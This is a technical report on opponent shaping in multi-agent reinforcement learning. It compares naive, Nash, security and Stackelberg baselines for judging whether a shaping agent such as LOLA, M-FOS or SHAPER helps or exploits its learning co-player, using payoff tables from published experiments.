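# Baselines and Welfare Criteria for Judging Whether Shaping a Learning Agent Is Cooperative or Exploitative

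## Shaping a learning opponent, and what a verdict on it consists of

Opponent shaping is a family of methods in multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error while they interact. An agent that uses such a method, a *shaper*, chooses its actions partly for their effect on what its co-player, the *learner*, comes to learn. The word "opponent" is used loosely, since in most of the games both agents can gain or lose together. Researchers took up opponent shaping because self-interested agents that learn side by side often settle into outcomes that are bad for all of them. A shaper can lead the pair out of such an outcome, but it can also lead them to one that mainly benefits itself.

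The literature calls some of these results cooperation and others exploitation, and the labels can surprise a newcomer. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method LOLA and described it in closing as a way to exploit a naive learner, although the naive learner in its experiment earned more against LOLA than against another naive learner. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) puts its remark that naive learners benefit from shaping under the heading "Exploitation of naive agents". These descriptions need not be contradictory. The naive learner also earned less than LOLA did, so whether it was exploited depends on whether its earnings are compared with LOLA's or with what it would have earned against another naive learner. Authors seldom state which comparison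 they are using.

### The repeated game and its payoffs

In a repeated game, the same players play the same small game round after round. Each player has a set of actions and a reward function that turns all the players' actions into a number. In each round, all players choose at the same moment, collect their rewards and see what the others did, so later choices can depend on the history. A *policy* is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions based on the history.

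Most work on shaping uses the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player either cooperates or defects. This report uses the version in Foerster and colleagues' experiments as its reference prisoner's dilemma. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Player defects** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

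The payoffs in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* stand for years in prison, but they are quicker to read as follows. Both players start at −2, and a player who cooperates loses 1 and gives the other player 2, whatever the other player does. Within a single round, a player is therefore always 1 better off defecting, yet two cooperators each end up 1 better off than two defectors.

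The one-shot game has a single Nash equilibrium (a pair of policies from which neither player gains by departing alone), which is mutual defection. The infinitely repeated game has infinitely many. In one, both players always defect and get −2 per round. In another, both play tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other's last move, and get −1 per round. Payoffs for the repeated game are usually per-round averages with later rounds discounted slightly, on the same scale as the table. Raw scores from different papers should not be compared directly, because the papers use different payoffs. Meulemans and colleagues add 2 to every entry in the reference table, while *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives each player 3 for mutual cooperation and, when only one defects, gives the defector 5 and the cooperator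 0.

### Why two naive learners end in defection

A *naive learner* improves its own payoff while it treats the other agent as a fixed part of the environment. Write θ_L for the numbers that define the learner's policy. In the prisoner's dilemma five probabilities are often enough: the chance of cooperating in the first round, and after each of the four possible results of the previous round. Write θ_S for the partner's numbers and V_L for the learner's expected payoff in the repeated game. After each stretch of play the naive learner takes a small step uphill:

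θ_L ← θ_L + η · ∂V_L(θ_S, θ_L) / ∂θ_L

Here η is the step size. The rule is naive only in that its derivative holds θ_S constant. If the partner really did keep θ_S fixed, the rule would be a sensible way to look for a good reply.

Two such learners tend to end up defecting against each other. Suppose the partner cooperates with probability p after the learner has cooperated and with probability q after it has defected. Cooperating once lowers the learner's payoff by 1 now and raises its expected payoff in the next round by 2(p − q), discounted by a factor γ. The learner therefore gains from cooperating only if 2γ(p − q) is greater than 1. With γ at 0.96, the value in the LOLA experiments, the gap between p and q has to exceed 0.52. Randomly drawn starting policies seldom have a gap that large, so both learners' gradients usually point towards defection. As both defect more, they also reciprocate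 less, which further weakens the incentive to cooperate. In 50 training runs, Foerster and colleagues found an average payoff of −1.98 per round. The result is not limited to small tabular policies. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained two copies of a small language model as naive learners in a prisoner's dilemma, and the copies also converged on mutual defection. This is only a tendency, since a pair that starts with enough reciprocity can escape it.

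### What a shaper does differently

The missing piece in naive learning is that the partner will move, and that the direction of its move depends on how one plays. LOLA puts this into the objective. The shaper maximises its payoff as it will stand after the learner's next naive step:

V_S(θ_S, θ_L + Δθ_L), where Δθ_L = η · ∂V_L(θ_S, θ_L) / ∂θ_L

Since θ_S appears inside Δθ_L, the shaper can calculate how changing its own policy would change the learner's update. The shaper's own update has two terms. The first is the naive gradient. The second is the product of how much the shaper gains when the learner's policy shifts and how much the shaper's policy alters that shift. In the prisoner's dilemma, the second term favours reciprocity, because a shaper that widens the gap between p and q past the threshold turns the learner's gradient towards cooperation. Two LOLA agents trained together mostly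 learned tit-for-tat and averaged a payoff of −1.06.

However, this objective includes only the shaper's own payoff, and reciprocity can be generous or stingy. Suppose a shaper cooperates with probability 0.6 in the first round and after the learner cooperates, but never after the learner defects. The gap is 0.6, so cooperation is still the learner's best course. If the learner always cooperates, it gets −1.8 per round and the shaper gets −0.6. Compared with mutual defection, the shaper gains 1.4 and the learner 0.2. In the long run, this seven-to-one ratio holds however often the learner cooperates. This is *extortion*, a type of strategy William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012, in which one player keeps its gain over the mutual-defection payoff at a fixed multiple of the other player's gain.

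LOLA looks one update ahead, needs the learner's parameters or an estimate of them, and assumes that the learner is naive, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) calls LOLA myopic and recasts shaping as one long decision problem, a "meta-game" in which each step is a whole stretch of play between learner updates. The state is the pair of current policies, and the shaper's action is to choose its next policy. Its reward is what it earns with that policy, after which the learner updates and the next step begins. The shaper maximises its total reward over the whole sequence (100 updates in the paper's matrix games), using general-purpose optimisation that never differentiates through the learner's update. The whole sequence, including the learner's updates, is one *shaping episode*, although papers often use "episode" for a single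 stretch of play between updates.

The longer horizon lets a shaper benefit from being patient. Lu and colleagues' shaper, M-FOS, played tit-for-tat until a naive learner had become cooperative enough, then alternated between an extortion-like policy and plain defection. In Garcia Segura and colleagues' language-model version, a shaping episode has five stretches of 20 rounds. The learner updates after each stretch, and the shaper updates only at the end of the episode. The shaper's prompt includes a running tally of past outcomes so that the shaper can detect the effect of its play.

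Lee and colleagues, whose method needs neither the learner's parameters nor its policy, offer a useful check that shaping is occurring. A naive learner ended up cooperating in 92.9% of rounds against their shaper. When they replayed the interaction using the shaper's final policy from the first match onward, the learner cooperated in only 14.1%. The changes in the shaper's policy during the original interaction were therefore necessary to produce the higher level of cooperation.

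A learner can also be shaped while its parameters stay fixed. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) froze a sequence model that had learned to infer its partner's strategy within a single game and adapt to it. They then trained a second agent with the frozen model as its only partner, and the second agent learned to extort the model by exploiting its in-context adaptation.

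Good shaping is hard to compute, though. In *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always bring the shaper's payoff within a certain fixed amount per round of what the best sequence of actions would earn. The result holds for a broad class of learners in general-sum games, where one side's gain need not be the other's loss. A learner's payoff in an experiment therefore depends on which shaper the researchers managed to train, and a better shaper might have lowered or raised that payoff.

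### Regret

A second line of work defines the learner by a guarantee and leaves its update rule open. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, study what an "optimizer", their name for the shaper, can earn from such a learner. Let a_t be the shaper's action in round t, c_t the learner's, and r the learner's reward. After T rounds the learner's *regret* is

Regret(T) = max_c Σ_t [ r(a_t, c) − r(a_t, c_t) ]

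A learner's regret after T rounds is how much more reward it would have earned by playing the best single action c in every round, against the same actions of the shaper. A *no-regret learner* has regret that grows more slowly than T, so its average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

Regret compares the learner's alternatives against the same actions by the shaper, so it leaves out how the shaper would have reacted to them. In the reference prisoner's dilemma, defection beats cooperation by exactly 1 in every round, so the learner's regret equals the number of rounds in which it cooperated. Suppose a tit-for-tat partner has brought a learner to steady cooperation. The learner earns −1 per round, but its regret still rises by 1 per round because defecting against the same unbroken cooperation would have earned 0. If it had actually defected throughout, the partner would have defected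 too, and the learner would have earned about −2 per round. A learner can therefore have low regret and still fare badly, or have high regret without anyone having exploited it. The example also shows that naive learners differ from no-regret learners, because a naive learner adjusts a policy for the whole repeated game and can settle into this kind of cooperation.

### The four parts of a verdict

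A claim that some shaping episode was cooperative or exploitative has four parts, whether or not its author states them.

The first is the outcome, a pair of payoffs **u = (u_S, u_L)**, where u_S is the shaper's payoff and u_L is the learner's. For the stingy reciprocator above, u = (−0.6, −1.8) once the learner always cooperates.

The baseline, **b = (b_S, b_L)**, is the pair of payoffs that the outcome is compared with. An experimenter can read u off the record of play but has to construct b, which is counterfactual, by running a different pair of agents or solving the game on paper. The baseline is close to (−2, −2) if the alternative is two naive learners, and equals (−1, −1) if the alternative is mutual cooperation.

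A welfare test then turns the two pairs into a judgement. The test may be whether anyone is worse off than at the baseline, whether the sum of payoffs has risen, or whether the gain is fairly divided. The same play can pass or fail depending on the baseline and the test. With a baseline of (−2, −2), the stingy reciprocator passes the first two tests, since both players gain and the sum rises from −4 to −2.4. With a baseline of (−1, −1), it fails both, since the learner is 0.8 worse off and the sum falls by 0.4. It also fails with the (−2, −2) baseline if the test requires the gain to be divided equally.

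The last part of a verdict is its scope, which sets whose payoffs count and over which rounds. M-FOS cooperates early and takes its profit later, so it looks more cooperative if payoffs are averaged over the opening rounds than if they are averaged over the closing ones. The scope must also specify whether to count payoffs to anyone besides the two players.

### Three senses of two words

"Cooperative" and "exploitative" have at least three meanings in this literature, and authors switch between them. Cooperation can be an *action*, the move labelled "cooperate" in the payoff table. In this sense the extorted learner cooperates all the time, so Meulemans and colleagues can write of "unfair cooperation" without contradiction. Cooperation can also be a *motive*. Garcia Segura and colleagues describe exploitative scenarios as those in which an agent seeks a one-sided advantage, and for one of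 their cooperative settings they altered the shaper's reward so that mutual cooperation gave it the highest reward. Or it can be a *result*, a change in the learner's payoff. The Cooperative AI Foundation article uses two of these senses within a few lines. It says that extortion is in a way prosocial, since it induces cooperation, and then calls that cooperation inequitable.

From here on, "cooperative" and "exploitative" describe results. If we judged only actions, we would class the learner whose payoff is −1.8 as a cooperating partner without considering that payoff. Motives would be hard to judge by because two LOLA agents mostly arrive at tit-for-tat even though each maximises only its own payoff.

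## Comparison with two naive learners

To find out what a shaper did to a learner, experimenters often look at what the learner would have earned if its partner had been a naive learner as well. They take the shaper out, put a naive learner in its seat, keep everything else the same (the game, the learner's starting policy, its step size, the number of updates) and run the pair again. The payoffs that the two naive learners reach are the *naive baseline*, (b_S, b_L), where b_S is the payoff of the naive learner in the shaper's seat. The effect of shaping on the learner is

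u_L − b_L

When b_L is −1.98, as in Foerster and colleagues' runs, the stingy reciprocator has a small positive effect of 0.18, because it leaves its learner with −1.8.

The naive pair serves as a control group. The learner and the game are the same in both runs, so a difference in the learner's payoff must come from the partner. If the partners differ only in whether they take the learner's learning into account, that must be the cause. Without this baseline, a payoff of −2 may mean that the partner exploited the learner, or that learners of its kind end at −2 with almost any partner in that game. The baseline is also practical, because anyone who has trained a shaper in a large gridworld can train two naive learners there too, whereas nobody can list the game's equilibria.

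However, replacing the shaper with a naive learner gives different baselines depending on whether the replacement starts untrained or already trained. The shaper itself has normally trained against a long series of learners, so it has already learned the game.

### Two controls in the same experiment

Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, used both kinds of replacement. Their method, SHAPER, is a single recurrent network that keeps its memory between stretches of play so that it can react to changes in the learner. They trained it by evolutionary search, froze its parameters and paired it with new learners. For the first control, they trained two randomly initialised naive learners together. For the second, they froze one agent from such a trained pair and trained a new naive learner against it. They used the second control to check that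 SHAPER did not succeed merely by preventing the learner from learning, as any competent agent might if it left a beginner with no rewards to learn from.

Khan and colleagues ran these comparisons in two gridworlds, among other games. In the Coin Game, each player has a colour. A player earns 1 for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. In "IPD in the Matrix" (iterated prisoner's dilemma), the agents collect Cooperate and Defect coins. When one agent hits the other with a beam, both receive the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma in which each agent's probability of cooperating is the share of its coins that are Cooperate coins. For example, an agent with one Cooperate coin and three Defect coins cooperates with probability 25%. They also used an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma with the reference payoffs, for which they report only the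 jointly trained control.

The table gives average payoffs, first for the shaper or its replacement and then for the learner. The gridworld figures are per stretch of play, and the prisoner's dilemma figures are per round. Good Shepherd is an earlier shaping method without memory.

| Learner's partner | Coin Game | IPD in the Matrix | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPER | 4.63, −3.35 | 22.44, 21.49 | −0.1, −2.8 |
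| Good Shepherd | 5.44, −4.17 | 16.16, 24.35 | −1.0, −1.3 |
| M-FOS, evolutionary search | 3.13, 2.27 | 15.49, 23.88 | −0.6, −2.3 |
| M-FOS, reinforcement learning | 0.94, −0.23 | 7.42, 7.28 | – |
| Naive learner, already trained | 0.70, −0.30 | 6.33, 6.96 | – |
| Naive learner, trained jointly | 0.47, 0.26 | 5.56, 5.56 | −2.0, −2.0 |

In IPD in the Matrix, the choice of control makes little difference to the result. SHAPER raised the learner's payoff by 15.9 over the jointly trained pair and by 14.5 over the other control. With Good Shepherd and the evolutionary version of M-FOS, the learner gained more and finished about 8 points ahead of the shaper. If exploitation meant earning more than one's partner, the learner would be the exploiter in those two cases, even though both sides gained a great deal over the naive baseline.

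Early in a shaping episode, SHAPER picked up almost all the coins, especially the Defect coins, which left the learner mostly Cooperate coins to interact with. The learner earned some reward from these and came to prefer them. The difference u_L − b_L measures the outcome but not SHAPER's method, which was not especially gentle.

The Coin Game results are less consistent. With SHAPER, the learner lost 3.61 relative to the jointly trained pair and 3.05 relative to the trained replacement. The difference of 0.56 is roughly what a learner loses by meeting a competent partner instead of a beginner when neither partner is shaping it, so competence explains only a small part of SHAPER's effect. For M-FOS trained by reinforcement learning, however, the verdict depends on the control. The learner did clearly worse than in the jointly trained pair, losing 0.49, but gained 0.07 relative to the trained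 replacement. The reported spread over 100 runs implies a standard error of about 0.07 for that gain, so it is indistinguishable from zero.

Khan and colleagues warn against reading much into Coin Game results. They found that a trained agent could hold a newly initialised learner back simply by reaching every coin first, so they recommend checking beforehand that the learner can learn against a trained naive partner. Letting each agent see the grid from its own position helped, and learners then picked up about as many coins as their competent opponents. But the positions of agents and coins often reveal what has just happened, so even Good Shepherd, which has no memory of past play, did about as well as SHAPER. They conclude that the game is a poor test of shaping over extended sequences of actions. A negative effect in the Coin Game therefore shows that the learner fared worse beside the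 trained agent, but it is weaker evidence that the agent got its advantage by steering what the learner learned.

### What moves the baseline

Starting policies matter most when naive learning can lead to more than one outcome. Suppose that in the reference prisoner's dilemma a share s of naive pairs starts with enough reciprocity to end in cooperation, at −1 each, and the rest end in defection, at −2. The average baseline is then b_L = −2 + s, and the effect of the stingy reciprocator is −1.8 − (−2 + s) = 0.2 − s. On average, it benefits the learner if fewer than a fifth of naive pairs would have cooperated, and harms it if more would have. Foerster and colleagues' average corresponds to s of about 0.02, which makes the effect positive, but an experimenter who drew more reciprocal starting policies could find that the same shaper harms the learner.

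Experimenters start their naive learners in different ways. In some experiments, Meulemans and colleagues drew each naive learner's starting policy from a fixed set of ten. In another, where learning from scratch would have taken too long, they started each naive learner as a copy of a learning-aware agent in training. A control with two naive learners that both start as copies of a capable agent would be very different from one with two beginners.

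The learner's step size affects both terms of the subtraction. A learner with a tiny step size ends close to where it began, whoever its partner is, so it can have been shaped only a little, and any difference in its payoff reflects how the partners play against its starting policy. Khan and colleagues tuned the learner's step size and discount factor along with their shaping methods, so the learners in their results were partly selected for suiting the experiment. Lee and colleagues instead tested their shaper on a naive learner that learned faster than any used in the shaper's training.

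The result of a comparison can change with training length. When Khan and colleagues ran the Coin Game until payoffs settled, which took 5,000 stretches of play, the learner facing the trained naive partner improved from −0.30 to 0.26, while the learner facing M-FOS trained by reinforcement learning stayed at −0.23. The apparently harmless agent now lowered its learner's payoff by 0.49 relative to the second control as well, so the earlier absence of harm seems to have come from a control learner that had not finished learning. Stopping early can also hide an effect. Lee and colleagues' Coin Game tournament lasted 16 stretches of play, and they point out that one of the methods entered, Reciprocator, begins to influence its partner only after about 25.

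Even with all the settings fixed, the naive baseline can change from run to run, as in Chicken, for instance. Lee and colleagues met a similar difficulty when they tried to confirm that Reciprocator works in the Coin Game. They set a threshold in advance, but a pair of naive learners with no Reciprocator present also met it in one of two control runs, so they judged the check uninformative. Without the control, they would have credited Reciprocator with a result that naive learners sometimes reach by themselves.

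Chance variation in the baseline can look like an effect of shaping, as it does in one zero-sum game. In Khan and colleagues' gridworld version of matching pennies, one player wins by matching the other, who wins by not matching. Both players earn zero at equilibrium, and Good Shepherd and its learner each earned exactly that. When two naive learners trained together, however, the one in the learner's seat averaged 0.10. Subtracting this baseline therefore gives the learner a loss of 0.10 under Good Shepherd, which looks more like a result of chance in the baseline than harm from shaping.

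The averages over runs may also be unreliable. Khan and colleagues also report medians, and for M-FOS trained by reinforcement learning in the Coin Game these reverse the result, with the learner gaining 0.73 relative to the jointly trained control and losing 0.66 relative to the other. Several medians lie more than one standard deviation from the corresponding means, which is impossible if both describe the same numbers, so at least some of the figures must be wrong or come from other runs. SHAPER's effects have the same sign whether means or medians are used. Good Shepherd's learner in IPD in the Matrix has a mean of 24.35 but a median of 6.84, which is about what the trained naive control gives. That median may be an error, since the learner's mean in the longer runs is 25.43.

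Experimenters could pair their runs by starting the same learner from the same policy, once with the shaper and once with each of several naive partners. They could then calculate the difference in the learner's results for each pair and report how often it did worse with the shaper. This would distinguish a shaper that helps every learner a little from one that helps most learners but harms a few badly, though it would not settle which control is the right one.

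### A benefit measured against other shapers

Studies sometimes omit the naive baseline where a reader would expect it. Meulemans and colleagues introduce COALA-PG, a learning rule that trains a shaper by crediting each of its actions with the later rewards that follow from the learner's updates. They tested it on CleanUp-lite, a two-player game on a 5-by-4 grid with a river along one side and an orchard along the other. Dirt keeps appearing in the river, and fewer apples grow as it builds up, with none growing once there are three patches. Only apples earn reward, so cleaning the river earns nothing directly, though it benefits both players. A player can also zap the other, which usually freezes it for five steps.

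The COALA-PG agents led naive learners to zap less and to do considerably more of the cleaning than the agents did. The river was cleaner and there were more apples than with agents trained by competing methods such as M-FOS. Meulemans and colleagues base their remark that naive learners benefit from shaping on this experiment, in which the learners earned more than they did with the other agents.

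The appendix plots this comparison, but every curve is for a naive learner facing some learning-aware agent or a variant of one, never another naive learner. The plot therefore shows that u_L is higher with COALA-PG than with its competitors, but not whether u_L − b_L is positive or negative. In Khan and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, for example, the learner did better with M-FOS (−2.3) than with SHAPER (−2.8), but would have done better still with another naive learner (−2.0). The learners facing COALA-PG may well have gained in absolute terms, given the extra apples. But they also did most of the cleaning, and only a run with two naive learners could show whether the extra apples outweighed it.

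### How high a bar it sets

One objection to the naive baseline is that it makes the shaper look better than it should wherever naive learning ends badly. In the reference prisoner's dilemma with b = (−2, −2), suppose the learner always cooperates and the shaper cooperates half the time. The learner's payoff is the average of −1 and −3, which is −2, and the shaper's is the average of −1 and 0, which is −0.5. If the shaper cooperates very slightly more often than this, it gains nearly 1.5 over the baseline while the learner gains almost nothing, yet by the naive baseline it has still benefited the learner. The shaper gets credit for improving on a failure of the learner's own algorithm, even though tit-for-tat would have given both players −1.

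Some shapers fail even this test, though. Compared with the naive pair in Khan and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, learners earned 0.8 less per round against SHAPER and 0.3 less against M-FOS, but 0.7 more against Good Shepherd. When Lee and colleagues reproduced M-FOS with its original settings, its learner also did worse, earning −2.17 compared with −1.98 for two naive learners in their reproduction of the LOLA result. A shaper with a fixed policy could not keep a learner below −2 once the learner had found its best reply, because always defecting earns at least −2. SHAPER and M-FOS probably keep their learners below −2 by changing their play while the learners are still adjusting.

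The bar is not low in every game. In Chicken, each player swerves or drives straight. In Lee and colleagues' version, players get 3 each if both swerve and nothing if they crash. If only one swerves, that player gets 1 and the other gets 4. Lee and colleagues report the naive pair's result only as 0.85 on a scale where 0 is the worst method's score against its own copies and 1 is the best method's. The best method averaged about 2.9 with its copies and no payoff can be negative, so the naive pair must have earned roughly 2.5 or more. A naive learner earned no more than 2.34 with any of the six other partners in the tournament, so by this estimate all six left it worse off than another naive learner would have.

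A good answer to the complaint that the naive baseline sets a low bar is that it describes what would have happened without the shaper. If a learner would otherwise have met another naive learner and ended at −2, a shaper that brings it to −1.8 has made it better off. The payoff of −1 that it might have had with an ideal partner is irrelevant to the shaper's effect. This seems right as an account of cause and effect, but it assumes that a naive learner would have taken the shaper's place. Experimenters choose the naive partner because it makes a clean control. Outside the laboratory, the alternative might be a different shaper, a reciprocator, or no partner at all.

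### Which partner the learner would choose

We can loosen that assumption by comparing the shaper with a list of alternative partners instead of just one. Let u_L(P) be what the learner earns with partner P. The learner would choose shaper S if u_L(S) is at least as high as u_L(P) for every other available partner P. The naive baseline is the special case in which the only other partner is a naive learner.

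*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) has results that can be read this way. Advantage Alignment is a shaping method that makes an agent favour actions that are good for the other player when the interaction has so far gone well for the agent, and avoid them when it has gone badly. Its developers paired the trained agents with a league of other policies in a version of the Coin Game. The league included agents trained with three other shaping methods (LOQA, POLA and M-FOS), an agent that always cooperates by taking only its own coins, one that always defects and one that acts at random. The table gives the average reward of each row's policy when paired with each column's policy.

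| Chooser | Advantage Alignment | LOQA | POLA | M-FOS | Always cooperate | Always defect | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage Alignment | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.35 | −0.08 | 0.26 |
| LOQA | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.35 | −0.05 | 0.26 |
| POLA | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.38 | −0.03 | 0.24 |
| M-FOS | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.32 | −0.42 | 0.20 |
| Always cooperate | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.35 | −0.27 | 0.05 |
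| Always defect | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| Random | −0.18 | −0.15 | −0.13 | −0.21 | 0.11 | −0.53 | −0.01 |

Advantage Alignment looks like a decent partner here. An unconditional cooperator earns 0.31 with it and only 0.03 with M-FOS, while an unconditional defector earns 0.15 with it and nothing with another defector. But every policy in the league, including the defector, earns the most with the unconditional cooperator, so none would choose Advantage Alignment first. The defector also earns more with M-FOS or the random agent than with any partner that retaliates. Partner choice therefore favors agents that are easy to exploit. A policy may pass over a shaper because the shaper exploits its partners or because the shaper doesn't let them exploit it.

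The Coin Game league has no naive learner, but a second league in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* does. In this Negotiation Game, two agents bid simultaneously for items that they value differently. Both do well if each bids high only for the items it values more, but poorly if each bids high for everything. The naive learners are agents trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They bid high for everything and earned 0.30 each against one another. When a PPO agent played with an Advantage Alignment agent, the PPO agent earned 0.34, which is 0.04 above the naive baseline, and the shaper earned 0.29, which is 0.01 below it. The PPO agent earned more, 0.40, with a partner that PPO had trained to maximise the sum of both players' rewards, and that partner earned 0.27.

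These leagues provide limited evidence about shaping because their entrants are finished policies that meet for the first time. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* describes the evaluation as one of fixed policies, so no policy updates during the matches. The results measure how much reward each policy's partner receives after training is over, but they don't show what a learner would have learned by training with that partner. Lee and colleagues also tried to reproduce Advantage Alignment's prisoner's dilemma result, for which no code was available, and failed on all six attempts. Those failures don't bear directly on the two leagues, but they are a reason for some caution about the method.

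The tournament run by Lee and colleagues comes closer to a real choice of partner, because its naive learner does learn, over 50 matches of 20 rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, the naive learner earned 2.60 per round with a version of LOLA, which earned 2.90. It earned 1.93 with a reconstruction of COALA-PG and the same with Reciprocator, which earned only 1.08. It earned 1.57 with SHAPER and 1.08 with M-FOS. It earned the least, 0.90, with Lee and colleagues' own method, which earned 3.96 in that pairing and won the tournament on average score. Of the eight partners, LOLA was therefore the best for the naive learner's own score and the tournament winner was the worst. The eight did not include another naive learner, so the ranking alone does not show which of them left the naive learner worse off than the baseline of two naive learners.

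## Comparison with equilibrium and minimax payoffs

A naive baseline varies with starting policies, step sizes and training length. Calculating a baseline from the game's payoff table avoids this variation. Three candidates are the players' payoffs at a Nash equilibrium, the payoff the learner can guarantee itself, and the players' payoffs when the shaper commits in advance to its best strategy. These coincide in some games, but in others the learner's payoff can be above one and below another.

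### The three payoffs

A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each action. Write σ_S and σ_L for the mixed strategies of the shaper and the learner. They form a *Nash equilibrium* if neither player can raise its own payoff by changing its strategy alone:

u_S(σ_S, σ_L) ≥ u_S(σ′_S, σ_L) and u_L(σ_S, σ_L) ≥ u_L(σ_S, σ′_L), for all σ′_S and σ′_L

The learner's *security payoff* is the most that it can guarantee itself whatever the shaper does:

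v_L = max_{σ_L} min_a u_L(a, σ_L)

Here a runs over the shaper's actions. The learner looks up the worst case of each mixed strategy and picks the strategy whose worst case is best. The *minimax payoff* reverses the order. The shaper chooses a mixed strategy to hurt the learner, and the learner then replies as well as it can:

min_{σ_S} max_c u_L(σ_S, c)

In a two-player game with mixed strategies, the highest expected payoff a player can guarantee itself equals the lowest payoff its opponent can hold it to, by von Neumann's minimax theorem. Each player therefore has a single security payoff.

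In the reference prisoner's dilemma, a learner that cooperates with probability x does worst when the shaper defects, which gives it an expected payoff of −3x − 2(1 − x) = −2 − x. This is highest at x = 0, so the security payoff is −2. In matching pennies, suppose the learner wins 1 for a match and loses 1 otherwise. If it shows heads with probability x, its worst-case expected payoff is −|2x − 1|. This is highest at x = 1/2, so the security payoff is 0. Without mixing, the learner could guarantee only −1.

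The *Stackelberg value* belongs to the shaper. Suppose the shaper commits to a mixed strategy and the learner sees it and best-responds, with ties going the shaper's way:

V_S = max_{σ_S} max_{c ∈ BR(σ_S)} u_S(σ_S, c)

BR(σ_S) is the set of the learner's best replies. The resulting pair of payoffs can serve as a baseline for both players. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) explains that the option to commit to a mixed strategy never hurts the leader, because the leader could always commit to its own part of a Nash equilibrium, and the follower's part would still be a best reply. This argument does not establish the same for the follower.

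The three baselines coincide in any zero-sum game, by the minimax theorem. In matching pennies they are all 0, and the learner loses whatever the shaper wins above that. They also coincide in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where both players defect in equilibrium, defection gives each player the highest guaranteed payoff, and the learner would defect against any commitment by the shaper.

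### Many equilibria, one security payoff

A Nash baseline is ambiguous when a game has several equilibria with different payoffs. Lee and colleagues' version of Chicken has three. In two of them, one player swerves and gets 1 while the other drives straight and gets 4. In the third, each player swerves half the time and averages 2. The learner's Nash payoff is therefore 1, 2 or 4. The naive learner's best result with the other agents in the tournament, 2.34, is higher than two of these payoffs and much lower than the third.

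Repetition makes the problem far worse. According to the *folk theorem*, sufficiently patient players of an infinitely repeated game can sustain almost any outcome in equilibrium. The outcome only has to be feasible, meaning that some pattern of joint play produces it on average, and give each player more than its security payoff. Both players follow the pattern, and if one departs from it, the other holds that player to its security payoff from then on. The departing player gains once and loses in every later round. In the reference prisoner's dilemma, a player that breaks off mutual cooperation gains 1 immediately and then loses 1 per round, so it gains nothing overall by defecting if the discount factor γ is at least 0.5. The threat is credible here because mutual defection is itself an equilibrium. In other games the punisher may need an incentive to carry out the punishment, which the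 full proof provides.

For very patient players, the equilibrium payoffs of the repeated prisoner's dilemma fill a four-sided region with corners at (−2, −2), (−0.5, −2), (−1, −1) and (−2, −0.5), with the shaper's payoff first. The payoffs of the stingy reciprocator and its fully cooperative learner, (−0.6, −1.8), lie on the edge of this region. The learner does better there than at mutual defection, worse than at mutual cooperation, and 1.3 worse than at its best equilibrium. All three benchmarks are Nash payoffs, so "the Nash payoff" does not identify a single baseline. A patient shaper could get roughly −0.5, its payoff at the corner (−0.5, −2), by committing to a policy for the whole repeated game. Its Stackelberg value in the repeated game is therefore −0.5, compared with −2 in a single round.

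Even a unique equilibrium may not show what would have happened without the shaper because, as *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) points out, learning doesn't in general lead players quickly to a Nash equilibrium. If both players are no-regret learners, the record of their play approaches a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, a distribution over pairs of actions from which neither player would gain by switching to one fixed action throughout. Every Nash equilibrium satisfies this condition, but so do many other distributions. Nash equilibria can also be hard to find. Conitzer notes that no known algorithm efficiently finds one in every two-player game, whereas one can efficiently compute the leader's best commitment by solving one linear program for each of the follower's actions.

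The security payoff has none of these difficulties, but it is low, because it is what a learner can get from a partner that is trying to hurt it. In the prisoner's dilemma it equals the payoff from mutual defection, and in this version of Chicken it is 1, while two naive learners earned roughly 2.5 or more. A careful learner could get the security payoff even from a hostile partner, so leaving the learner above it does not show that a shaper is cooperative. A payoff below it is a much more serious sign, since the learner would have done better by ignoring the shaper and playing safe.

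### A small game in which the baselines disagree

In the next game the shaper picks the row and the learner picks the column, and the shaper's payoff comes first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Down** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

This game is the same as an example in Conitzer's article, except that each of the leader's payoffs is 1 higher and the follower's payoff at Down-Right is 2 instead of 1.

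The shaper gets 1 more from Up than from Down in either column. A learner that expects Up prefers Left, which gives it 1 instead of 0, so the only equilibrium is Up-Left, at (2, 1). The Nash and naive baselines agree in this game, because two naive learners that each adjust a single probability would also end up at Up-Left. The row player always drifts towards Up, and the column player then drifts towards Left.

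If the shaper commits to Down, the learner replies with Right and both do better, at (3, 2). The commitment has to be binding, because once the learner plays Right, the shaper could get 4 by switching to Up. A learner that foresaw the switch would go back to Left.

The shaper can do still better by mixing. If it plays Up with probability p, the learner gets p from Left and 2(1 − p) from Right, so it prefers Right as long as p is below 2/3. The payoffs are then

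(u_S, u_L) = (3 + p, 2 − 2p)

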